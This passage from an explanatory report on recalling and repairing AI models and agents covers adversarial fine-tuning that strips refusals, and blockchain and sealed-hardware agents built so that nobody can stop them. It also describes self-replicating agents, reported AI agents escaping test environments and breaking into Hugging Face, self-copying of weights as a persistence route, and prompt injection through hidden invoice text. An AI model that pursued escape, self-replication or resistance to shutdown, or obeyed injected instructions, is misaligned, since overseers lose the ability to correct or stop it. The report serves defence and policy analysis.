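Here L is the model's error in reproducing safe answers, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked version counts. The model learns to give safe answers both with and without δ added. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER uses each δ for many rounds of defence before computing a new one.

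The results depend heavily on the attacker's data. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, a version with ordinary safety training complied with 56% of the harmful requests in a standard test, while the PATCHER version complied with 18%. The paper's headline reductions, of 53% to 68%, all come from that dataset. After fine-tuning on another dataset, Toxic-DPO, PATCHER lowered compliance only from 76% to 71%. The older specialised defences tested mostly did worse than ordinary safety training. A developer could reasonably use PATCHER as an extra obstacle, but these compliance rates are too high for a developer to rely on it for a model that could help someone do serious harm.

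### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

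The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival. The version altered for hacking scored below o3 on every hacking test, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices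 meaningful help to create known threats.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also did not give the rival open models similar training, so the comparison with those models is uncertain.

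The results for gpt-oss are less encouraging about data filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. A model may still learn a subject from half the material, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter tried to remove all of it.

More seriously, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss will go out of date while the weights stay in use. The tests measured what an attacker could do with the methods and software of August 2025, and a better harness may later get more out of the same weights. OpenAI can repeat the tests with newer tools, but if the model failed them, the company could only warn people and stop distributing its own copies. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin between what its testers achieve and what it would consider unacceptable.

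### What users gain

The permanence of published weights also protects the people who depend on them. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it could not take gpt-oss away from a clinic that had built its records system around that model. A downloaded model also does not change silently. If the file's hash matches that of the version outsiders tested, the clinic knows that the test results still apply to the weights it runs.

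Users can repair an open model without waiting for its developer. Several vendors never replied to LayerX about the password theft it had found in their AI browsers. With an open-weight agent, LayerX or anyone else with the skill could have retrained the model and published the result, though other users would still have had to trust that version and install it. Bengio and colleagues caution that having more people examine a model makes finding a flaw more likely but does not guarantee it.

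Open weights can also help defenders. In August 2026, Udinmwen reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 had helped contain an intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while US politicians were considering a ban on open weights. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that defenders respond faster when they can adapt a model and run it on their own machines instead of depending on a few closed providers.

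These are good reasons to publish most models, because even a badly altered version could do only limited harm. They are weaker for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, since the harm from one malicious user could outweigh a great deal of convenience and independence. Once a developer publishes a model, much of the power to recall it passes to whoever runs it. A company that uses an open-weight model on 500 of its own servers can replace every copy in an afternoon, if someone on its staff watches for corrections.

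## Blockchain-based agents: who can change or stop them

When developers publish a model's weights, they lose the power to recall it as a side effect. Some developers of blockchain-based agents give up control on purpose, so that no single person, including themselves, can change or stop the agent. In practice, they usually give up control of only some of the agent's parts.

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Thousands of computers keep copies of it and follow common rules for accepting new entries, so no single operator can rewrite it. A wallet holds the cryptographic keys that authorise payments from an address on that record. Any person or program that has the keys can spend the money at that address.

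### What is on the blockchain and what is not

A hypothetical agent manages a $2 million lending fund for people who have bought its tokens. A smart contract holds the money and sets the rules for paying it out. A language model reads market news and proposes loans. Ordinary software on a rented server sends prompts to the model, turns its answers into transactions and signs them with the wallet key. The token holders vote on changes to the contract.

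Only this agent's contract, payments and perhaps votes are on the blockchain, though people would probably describe the whole agent as running there. The model runs elsewhere, mainly because of cost. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that computing on a blockchain can cost several orders of magnitude more than ordinary cloud computing in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies combine.

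A different party can control each part of the agent. The server's owner can shut it down. The model's provider can change or withdraw the model, possibly without telling anyone and without any change to the contract. Anyone with the wallet key can sign in the agent's place. The token holders can change the contract, but they have no power over the server unless its operator has agreed to follow their votes.

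Allen and colleagues list it as a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay for things without a person approving each payment. It does not improve the agent's decisions or prevent anyone from switching off its server.

An entry in a public register does not prove that an agent is running. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts. Of these, 7,856 had no link to a description of what the agent does, and the other 2,144 had a link that did not necessarily work. The descriptions and service addresses are stored off the blockchain, so a permanent entry may refer to an agent that stopped running long ago or never started.

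The type of wallet affects how easily an owner can contain a fault. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a traditional Ethereum account has one private key, which has to sign every transaction. Newer accounts are smart contracts and can have more detailed rules, so an owner can keep the main key and give the agent a temporary one that expires or has a spending limit.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing spending caps and lists of approved recipients as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply if the agent's other software goes wrong. If the lending agent's model started approving bad loans, a cap of $20,000 a day would limit the loss during a six-day repair to $120,000, or 6% of the fund.

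### How developers repair a contract

Smart contracts are permanent by default. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains that nobody, not even the person who deployed a contract, can modify or end it unless its code allows it.

The most common way to make a contract's code changeable is to use a proxy. Users send their requests to a proxy contract, whose address never changes. The proxy stores the address of a second contract, which contains the working code, and runs that code for each request. To fix a fault, developers publish a new working contract and change the stored address. The next request runs the new code, so every user of that proxy gets the fix without installing anything, and no user can decline it. Some proxies rely on a shared intermediate contract, which developers can update to repair all of them at once. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their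 Security Implications* (2024) found 20,591 proxies of this kind.

Replacing the code is risky because the money and records stay in the proxy, and new code that expects the records in a different order can misread them. *USCSA* (2025) lists this among the known weaknesses of proxies, along with careless set-up and missing checks on who may upgrade. An upgrade can also break other people's contracts. If it removes a function that an unchangeable contract depends on, that contract can become permanently unusable, according to *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025).

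A pause function works faster than an upgrade. Someone with the right key pauses the contract, which then rejects certain requests until someone unpauses it. Developers have to decide in advance which requests a pause blocks. In the lending fund, it should probably block new loans but still let borrowers repay.

These powers are only as safe as the keys that control them. If a single key controls upgrades, its holder can act quickly, but a thief needs to steal only that key, and if the holder loses it, nobody can repair the contract. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) treats a single key controlling an application with thousands of users as a sign of bad governance. Developers can instead give keys to five people and require any three to sign. The group can then lose two keys and still make repairs, while a thief has to steal three.

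Many projects also hold a vote of token holders, then keep an approved change in a public queue for a period called a "timelock" before it takes effect. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations that run their contracts by vote, points out that a timelock can stop an unsafe change only if somebody has the power to cancel it while it waits. Once an upgrade takes effect, it may be impossible to reverse, because it can rewrite the voting rules or permissions needed to reverse it.

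### A six-day repair

Suppose the lending fund has 10 million voting tokens. A change needs a majority in a three-day vote, and the vote counts only if holders of at least 20% of the tokens take part (the quorum). An approved change then waits two days before it can take effect. Any three of five appointed guardians can pause the contract. A researcher finds a flaw that lets borrowers withdraw their collateral twice.

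- Monday, noon: The researcher privately reports the flaw.
- Monday, 2 p.m.: Three guardians sign, and the contract stops accepting withdrawals.
- Tuesday, noon: The developers finish a corrected contract and propose it.
- Friday, noon: Voting closes. Holders of 2.6 million tokens have voted, above the quorum of 2 million, with 2.1 million in favour.
- Sunday, noon: The delay ends. Someone submits the final transaction, the proxy switches to the new code, and the guardians lift the pause.

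The guardians contained the fault in two hours, but repairing it took six days. If the fix takes one day to write, the repair takes 1 + 3*n* + 2 days, where *n* is the number of votes needed. If holders of only 1.9 million tokens had voted, the proposal would have failed even if they had all voted in favour. An immediate second vote would then have delayed the repair to the following Wednesday, nine days after the report.

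Without the guardians, borrowers could have exploited the flaw until the fix took effect. The proposal would even have helped them find it, since anyone can compare the new code with the old. OpenClaw's advisories also help attackers find flaws, but OpenClaw users can update as soon as they read an advisory, while the fund's users would have to wait for the vote and the delay.

The fund could let the guardians install urgent fixes without a vote, but then three people could replace the code that controls everyone's money. *Bridging Immutability with Flexibility* (2025) proposes the less drastic option of letting stakeholders pause a possibly faulty version while they consider an upgrade. Proposals expire after a set period, so an unresolved one cannot block the process indefinitely.

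### When there is no upgrade key

If the lending fund's contract had no proxy, pause function or upgrade key, its developers would be in much the same position as the publisher of an open-weight model. They could release a corrected contract and ask people to move their money to it. *DeFeed* (2025) warns that users' funds may remain at risk in the old contract until they do. Sometimes users cannot move their money at all. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) mentions millions of dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, locked in broken contracts.

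A faulty contract that nobody can change is in one respect worse than a faulty downloaded model, because a model's user can at least retrain or delete their own copy. But developers can track users' move to a new contract, because the blockchain publicly records how much money is still in the old one, whereas nobody knows how many OpenClaw users have installed a given fix.

Most smart contracts appear to have no built-in way to replace their code. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classified 3% of 44 million contracts (about 1.3 million) as upgradeable proxies. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts* started from 60 million contracts and counted only 43,650 upgradeable proxies, largely because it grouped identical contracts and left out those that other contracts had mass-produced. Those 43,650 held more than 736,000 ether, so upgradeable contracts matter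 even though they are few. They are also hard to detect. The 2023 survey found that about 70% of the contracts a popular analysis tool first flagged as upgradeable proxies were false positives.

Developers seldom use their power to upgrade smart contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) examined 32,186 proxies on Ethereum and found that only 583 (1.8%) had ever switched to new code, though at least one had used 25 versions. Many of the others may not have been upgraded because they had no serious faults or no users.

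It can also be hard to tell who could upgrade a contract. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* checked 42,057 proxies built to a common standard that reserves a place for the administrator's address. That place was empty in 19,619 of them. None of these studies counts AI agents separately, so the share of blockchain-based agents that someone can repair is unknown.

### The DAO

The people who run a blockchain can reverse a contract's actions, even if the contract's developers made no provision for this, but only by changing the blockchain itself. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose token holders voted on which projects to support. In 2016, attackers took ether worth more than $60 million from the fund by exploiting a "reentrancy" flaw. The fund's contract sent money before updating the recipient's balance, so the attackers' own contract could withdraw the same money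 repeatedly.

Hu and Fangting (2026) note in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that stopping this one contract took a contested "hard fork" of the whole network. A hard fork changes a blockchain's rules in a way that older software rejects, so everyone who helps run the network has to choose between the old rules and the new ones. Supporters of the reversal installed new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Opponents kept the old rules, and their version still runs as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic.

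The reversal affected everyone who used Ethereum, including people who had never invested in The DAO. It worked because much of the community thought the loss justified it, so someone who lost $5,000 to a faulty trading agent could not expect the same help.

### Agents in sealed hardware

A contract can protect an agent's money from its operator, but the operator could still alter the software that decides how to spend the money. Some developers therefore run that software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change.

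The hardware computes a hash of the program, called its measurement, and produces a signed statement containing it, called an attestation. Someone elsewhere can then check that hash against the one they expect. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) lists three things that an attestation can prove: the right code ran, the protected environment is genuine, and secrets such as private keys stayed inside. The agent can create its own wallet key inside the protected environment, so that its developer never sees it. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes agents that own their wallet keys in this way as "self-sovereign".

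An attestation does not prove that the code is free of faults, since a buggy program also has a valid hash. If the sealed program calls a model on another company's servers, the attestation does not cover that model.

Sealing an agent also complicates repairs, because every patch changes the code and therefore its hash. Suppose a separate service holds the agent's wallet key and releases it only to versions whose hashes are on an approved list. A corrected version cannot use the wallet until someone adds its hash. If the developer controls the list, adding the hash takes minutes. If token holders control it, the patch has to go through a vote like the lending fund's. If the list can never be changed, no corrected version can get the key, and the developer would have to start a new agent with a new wallet and persuade people to switch.

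Removing the old version from the list is only a partial recall. New copies of that version could not get the key, but a copy that already had the key could keep using it until somebody stopped the machine.

Developers can also give up control for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes the agent tee_hee_he, which generated the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet inside an Intel TEE. No developer could act as the agent during its run, but the design included a timed release for recovering the credentials. A fault would last no longer than the run if someone used the recovered credentials to deal with it.

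The owner of a machine cannot look inside its TEE but can still stop the agent by turning the machine off. A dishonest owner might also restart the agent from an older saved state, which could bring back a harmful memory that a repair had removed. Allen and colleagues describe systems that prevent this by having TEEs on several machines jointly track the latest state, though this protection can slow the agent down.

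The hardware can also have faults. Allen and colleagues call side-channel attacks a recurring problem for TEEs. In these attacks, an attacker works out secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. If researchers show that a type of processor is unsafe, key services and users can stop accepting its attestations until the manufacturer repairs it. This would work as a partial recall, because agents on those processors could no longer obtain new keys or prove what code they run. But it would affect sound agents as well as faulty ones, and it could not take back a key that an attacker had already copied.

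### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computers with TEEs, launched the Spore.fun experiment on 25 December 2024. They wanted agents to cover their own costs and create new agents without human help. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment for four months and interviewed its developers.

Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent's program created offspring with slightly different settings. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong write that not even the person who deployed such an agent could control or stop it alone.

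The agents produced 13 descendants over four further generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The experiment's built-in way to end agents depended on what traders would pay for their tokens. An agent with few buyers would have destroyed itself whether or not it was harmful, and one with a harmful fault could have survived if its token was popular.

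People could still change later generations. Traders and bots known as "snipers" bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which wiped out the first generation of launches. A hastily written patch spread the second generation's money across seven possible launches, but ordinary buyers complained. The third generation launched its tokens at random in several phases. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) also describes token holders voting on the characteristics of an agent's offspring.

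Despite the sealed hardware, strangers could plant harmful material in an agent's memory just by writing to it on X, because each agent stored every reply and mention it received, and these influenced what it wrote later. If nobody outside the TEE can edit that memory, only the agent's own code can remove the harmful material.

The agents also depended on companies. According to Phala, its own TEE servers hosted their AI operations. The agents needed X to find buyers and the website Pump.fun to issue their tokens.

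### How near are unstoppable agents?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, expect agents to become much more independent than this. *Self-Sovereign Agent* says that agents that can sustain and extend their own operation without people are a "near-term possibility". It describes four levels of independence, with agents becoming harder to stop at each level.

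| Level | What the agent can do | What stopping it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out tasks with accounts and computing that a person supplies | Ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
| 2 | Earns enough to pay its own costs | Shutting down its host or account, however much money it has |
| 3 | Starts new copies of itself elsewhere | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also changes its own methods and code | Removing copies while adapting to the agent's changes |

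An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue E[*R*] at least covers its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Inference costs come from running the model, and retry costs come from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly made about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model whose maker reports running costs of about a dollar an hour. At that price, running the model for a full week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so the comparison only illustrates how small the margin can be.

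Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet. Most blockchain-based agents have a single source of income, typically the sale of speculative tokens, and a change in one platform's rules could end it. Neither speculation nor gifts are a dependable way to pay for servers. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own X account, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and supporters launched the token associated with it, although it is often cited as an agent that earned its own money.

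Other evidence also suggests that today's agents depend on people. *OpenLife* (2026) found that agents operating on the open internet had almost no way to earn money. Xu, who wants agents to become independent economic actors, concedes that everything they do now ultimately depends on a person with a legal identity, a bank account or cryptographic keys.

Agents that escape their limits do not necessarily try to keep themselves running. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* observes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on. The essay calls them rogue but not sovereign, and predicts truly sovereign agents "sooner or later".

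Some of these obstacles are likely to weaken. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which even the best agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but agents have become far more capable since then. Agents can also use open weights to avoid depending on a model provider. The need for hardware will last longer, because every copy has to run on a machine that somebody owns and can switch off.

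Qu and colleagues reply that control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent could move to a host that tolerates it. That is true, but prevalence matters a great deal for a recall. If hosts shut down 95 of an agent's 100 copies, they prevent most of the harm, provided the other five cannot quickly replace those lost. *Sovereign Agents* places agents on a spectrum by how strongly their infrastructure resists intervention, which avoids the question of whether an agent is unstoppable.

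Developers may also choose to keep some control. Copies that share a wallet with their developer would be easier to stop, because the developer could withdraw the money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones.

An agent that nobody can repair might arise by accident much sooner. Hu and Fangting imagine agents that keep trading after their owners die or lose their keys. Such an agent freezes when its wallet can no longer pay for transactions, but anyone can revive it by sending money, even decades later. Their paper is speculative fiction written as a technical standard, though people do lose keys in practice. A project that shares its upgrade key among several people, and replaces anyone who leaves, is less likely to abandon an agent this way.

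### Why some people want agents that nobody can change

Supporters of these designs mainly want protection from censorship and arbitrary decisions. Xu points out that anyone can create a cryptographic key pair and transact without approval from a government or bank. Allen and colleagues agree that blockchain payment systems can offer neutrality, which matters to people whose payments a company or state might block. For example, an agent that distributes donations to journalists under an authoritarian government would be much less useful if one official could order its operator to stop it.

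Developers also have commercial reasons to run agents on a blockchain. A platform can suspend an agent's account, limit its access or change the rules overnight. Users of GPT-4o lost the model without notice, and people who have built a business around an agent have more to lose.

An upgrade key can also be dangerous. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* describes upgraded contracts whose new code lets the owner or a chosen account transfer users' assets at will. A contract without an upgrade key rules out that kind of theft, so people who cannot trust the developer might reasonably prefer it, even though nobody can repair it.

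That argument is strongest for short, simple code that many people have checked, such as a rule that pays out donations only to an agreed list. It is much weaker for a language model and the software around it, because no one can test them in every situation. The lending fund could make its daily spending cap permanent and keep everything else repairable. Its timelock would give people who distrust an upgrade two days to withdraw their money before it takes effect, if a pause still allowed ordinary withdrawals. The fund could also make each pause expire after a week unless token holders renewed it, which would let three guardians contain a fault without giving them the power to close the fund permanently.

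## What a fix leaves behind: running tasks, memory and completed actions

When the lending fund's guardians lift the pause, the contract no longer has the flaw, but any money that borrowers wrongly withdrew before the pause is still gone. Fixing other agents likewise changes what they do next but leaves their unfinished tasks, stored memory, leaked credentials and completed actions as they were.

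Suppose a furniture company has an agent that pays its suppliers. On Monday the agent opens an invoice with hidden text that falsely says a timber supplier has a new bank account. The agent saves the account number to memory, sends three payments to the account and emails the details to a colleague. At noon on Wednesday the agent's vendor installs a version that ignores hidden text. By then the agent is halfway through a batch of 40 invoices, several of them from the timber supplier.

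### Unfinished tasks

The vendor could let the old version finish the batch but give it no new work, which engineers call draining. OpenClaw's automatic updater does this for up to 15 minutes. Draining avoids leaving work half done, but the old version still has the fault and could send the remaining timber payments to the thief. Draining is therefore more suitable for a fault that makes reports untidy than for one that misdirects money.

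Killing the task stops the payments immediately, but the agent's records may be wrong. If the vendor stops the agent just after it sends the bank the payment for invoice 20, but before it records the result, the new version may pay that invoice again. Developers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so the bank can reject a second request with the same number. This only works with services that check for duplicates.

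The vendor could also let the new version take over the batch. Even if both the model and the software around it are new, the old version wrote the task's history. That history may mention a tool that the update has renamed, which would probably cause a visible error. A line such as "bank details confirmed" is more dangerous, because the new version may treat it as a check that it has already done.

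It is safer to restart the task from a checkpoint (a copy of its state) saved before the agent opened the malicious invoice. The vendor can do this only if the software saved checkpoints and someone has worked out when the trouble began.

### Revoking access during a task

Running tasks can also keep permissions that have since been withdrawn. This was one lesson of a 2026 audit of OpenClaw by the security firm Trail of Bits, part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help find flaws, and human experts reviewed the results. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own recap. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed all those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

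A program that checks permissions only when a task starts can miss later changes to them. If an employee starts a six-hour task at 9 a.m. and an administrator removes the employee's access at 10, the agent could keep using that access until 3 p.m. The remedy is to check permissions again immediately before each action.

Frequent permission checks slow an agent down, so developers may have it reuse the last result for a while. If it refreshes its permissions every five minutes, access can last up to five minutes after it is withdrawn. OpenClaw had an earlier flaw of this kind, which version 2026.4.24 fixed. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw Token Revocation Bypass Vulnerability Disclosed* describes how someone with a revoked token could still run commands briefly, until the program next refreshed its records. An agent that makes payments can do a lot of damage in a few minutes, though the delay may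 not matter for one that sorts photographs.

The audit also found related mistakes that could undermine attempts to withdraw access. Permissions did not always carry over correctly between the steps of a request, so a limit on one step might not apply to the next. OpenClaw sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a block on one name might miss the others. In some cases the program checked one resource or action and then used a different one.

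### Contaminated memory

The furniture company's agent still has the false account number in memory. The new version ignores hidden text in invoices, but it may still rely on its own notes and use the number for the next timber payment.

The company could delete the entry, but anything derived from it, such as a supplier summary or a payment skill that contains the same number, would remain. If the software recorded the source of each memory, staff could more easily find everything that came from the malicious invoice, directly or through another entry.

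Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole memory, avoids the search but loses everything the agent has learned since. Suppose the company saves a snapshot every Sunday. The agent reads a malicious invoice on 3 March, and staff discover the problem on 20 March. The snapshots of 8 and 15 March both contain the false number, so the company has to restore the 1 March snapshot and lose 19 days of legitimate notes. Staff could check some of these notes and add them back, which is slow but probably worthwhile for an agent that handles money.

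If staff misjudge the date, they may restore the problem along with the memory. GuidePoint Security's *You’ve Contained the Threat* warns of this in ordinary computer systems, where an intruder may have altered the backups unnoticed. It also advises checking that a backup matches current settings and includes recent security fixes. Without that check, restoring a backup of the agent's whole machine could undo the patch by bringing back the old software.

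Some of an agent's memory is in places a snapshot does not cover. The colleague who received the agent's email may have copied the account number into a spreadsheet, and if the agent reads that spreadsheet next month, the number will be back in its context.

### Replacing credentials

A patch does not disable stolen passwords or access tokens, so the owner has to replace them. Replacing every credential the agent could read is sensible, because logs may not show which ones it leaked.

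People often do not know how many credentials there are. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloguing them before anything goes wrong, including keys for other programs, service accounts and delegation tokens, which let one program act for another. Saul also recommends working out in advance what the organisation can isolate without breaking systems it depends on, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

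The company should cancel the old credentials immediately, even though this stops the agent from working, and issue new ones only after it has installed the patch and cleaned the memory. Waiting for the patch before cancelling the old credentials gives the attacker longer to use them, and an agent that still has the fault may leak the new ones too.

Replacing credentials also does not undo everything an attacker has done with the old ones. Someone who got into an email account may have set up a rule that forwards new messages elsewhere, or created a second account. Changing a password does not always end open sessions, and the attacker still has the information from any documents they read.

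### Undoing what the agent did

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that "rollback restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions". OpenAI could return GPT-4o to an earlier version in a day, but it could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

Some actions have a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. For example, a refund offsets a payment, though both stay in the records. How much this repairs depends on the type of action and often on another person's cooperation.

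| Completed action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bank payment | Ask the bank or recipient to return it | The loss, if the recipient has emptied the account |
| Blockchain payment | Ask the recipient to send it back | The loss, if the recipient refuses, since the payment is final |
| Email | Send a correction | Anything the reader has already done because of it |
| Deleted file | Restore a backup | The loss of changes made after the backup |
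| Order for goods | Cancel or return it | Fees, or goods the seller will not take back |

Compensation can go wrong too. If staff rely on the faulty agent's own log, they may ask for a refund of a payment that never went through and miss one that did, so they should check the log against the bank's records. They should also usually undo the latest action first, because later actions can depend on earlier ones. If the agent opened a customer account and then placed an order through it, they need to cancel the order before closing the account.

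Delaying a risky action is easier than reversing it. Suppose an agent prepares 30 payments an hour, and the company holds each one for two hours before sending it. If staff stop the agent five hours after a fault begins, it has prepared 150 payments. They can cancel the last 60, but the other 90 have already gone out. A five-hour hold would have let staff cancel all 150, though suppliers would wait longer for their money. For an agent that answers emergency calls, even a one-minute delay could do more harm than the fault.

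### Checking an update first or rolling it back later

A rollback cannot undo an agent's actions, so it is better to catch a bad update before release. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured what a pre-release check catches and what drawbacks it has. They worked with simulated robots that retrain their own skills, and deliberately introduced 12 updates that made a skill worse.

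One safeguard, a "promotion gate", tested each new version of a skill and let it replace the old one only if it performed well enough. The gate blocked all 12 bad updates, but Qin and colleagues caution that the way they had calibrated it nearly guaranteed this result. It also rejected 22.5% of the good updates. The other safeguard would restore the previous version if it detected a drop in performance after release. It caught nine of the 12 bad updates, and all three misses came from runs with the same random seed (the number that sets a run's chance events).

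These results support checking updates first, but not relying on the check alone. A check like this one would also apply to urgent security patches, and might wrongly hold back more than one good patch in five. A company could switch off the dangerous function while it investigates a rejected patch, and keep the detector to catch bad updates that pass the check.

In a simulation, researchers can introduce the same fault repeatedly and know exactly which instances a detector missed, which is rarely possible with a product in use. But a simulated robot that drops a glass does no damage, so the study provides little evidence about the harm a bad update would do before a rollback. Deliberate faults may also be easier to notice than accidental ones, and 12 cases are too few for a reliable rate. The study also didn't include agents that send email or make payments.

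Even a successful rollback may not restore the old performance. Qin and colleagues point out that a robot's surroundings may have changed since the earlier version was trained. Similarly, a purchasing agent rolled back to last month's version may misread invoices that a supplier has since redesigned.

The study also shows how a safeguard can look better than it is. The researchers built a "shield" that screened each of the robot's movements. On five of the six tasks, it cut safety violations by 98% to 100%, but it did this by discarding whole movements, and the robot never completed a task. The researchers had at first judged the shield only by the violations it prevented. The furniture company could likewise end fraudulent payments by blocking all payments, so it should also count how many genuine invoices the agent still pays.

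Lonkar proposes a stricter check for agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. Let Δᵣ be the average change in the agent's score on measure *r*, where scores run from 0 to 1. An update has to meet three conditions:

- Δᵣ ≥ δᵣ for at least one main goal, where δᵣ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- Δᵣ ≥ −εᵣ for every protected ability, where εᵣ is the largest acceptable loss.
- The update passes every mandatory rule, such as a limit on which tools the agent may use.

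A high score cannot make up for a broken rule. The check compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version because, if each update were allowed to lose 0.02 compared with the one before, ten updates could lose 0.2 in total without any of them failing.

The agent must not have seen the test cases before, and the check may need many of them. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from the true value. In its simplest form, for one measure and a perfectly reliable scorer, the true change is at least

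D − √(2 ln(20) / *n*)

with 95% confidence, where D is the average change observed in *n* paired tests. If the old and new versions score equally well, so that D = 0, it takes about 2,400 tests to rule out a loss of more than 0.05. A company could run that many automated tests in a day, but it would struggle if a person had to judge each one. Lonkar's paper tests the statistics in a simplified simulation and has no results from a real agent.

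### When to restart

The furniture company still has to decide when to restart its agent. Some of the most detailed official advice on restarting agents is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices and was published in October, after a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

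The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity, so restoring the conditions in which the incident happened is not enough. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also recommends telling executives about the risks and then involving them in decisions to pause or restart a project.

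Some preparations the agencies recommend would make a safe restart easier. The agencies advise organisations to find and restrict "persistence mechanisms", which could let an agent's activity continue after a shutdown. Johnson mentions notes that agents might leave for one another, and the agencies are particularly concerned about agents copying their own weights. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If an organisation discards an agent's machine after each task, nothing stored there can affect the next one.

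That is easier for a laboratory, which can delete a test environment and build a new one, than for a business like the furniture company, which cannot delete its supplier records or its bank account. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they particularly concern unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

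The furniture company's incident would also fall outside the document's main definition. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. An attacker's instructions count as instructions, so an agent that obeys hidden text in an invoice does not qualify. The company should still make sure that the fault and anything it left behind are gone before restarting the agent.

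Deciding who should make these checks is harder when several organisations control the agent. The vendor can test whether the new version ignores hidden text, but only the company can tell which supplier details are genuine. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. Until there is better guidance, a vendor and its customer should agree in advance who may restart the agent and what each must check first.

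## Stopping an agent through the services it depends on

The furniture company and its vendor can discuss when to restart their agent, but sometimes nobody can contact the person who runs a faulty agent, and its developers have no access to that copy. Outside companies may still be able to stop it, because they usually supply most of what an agent needs, which includes a model, a computer, accounts and often money.

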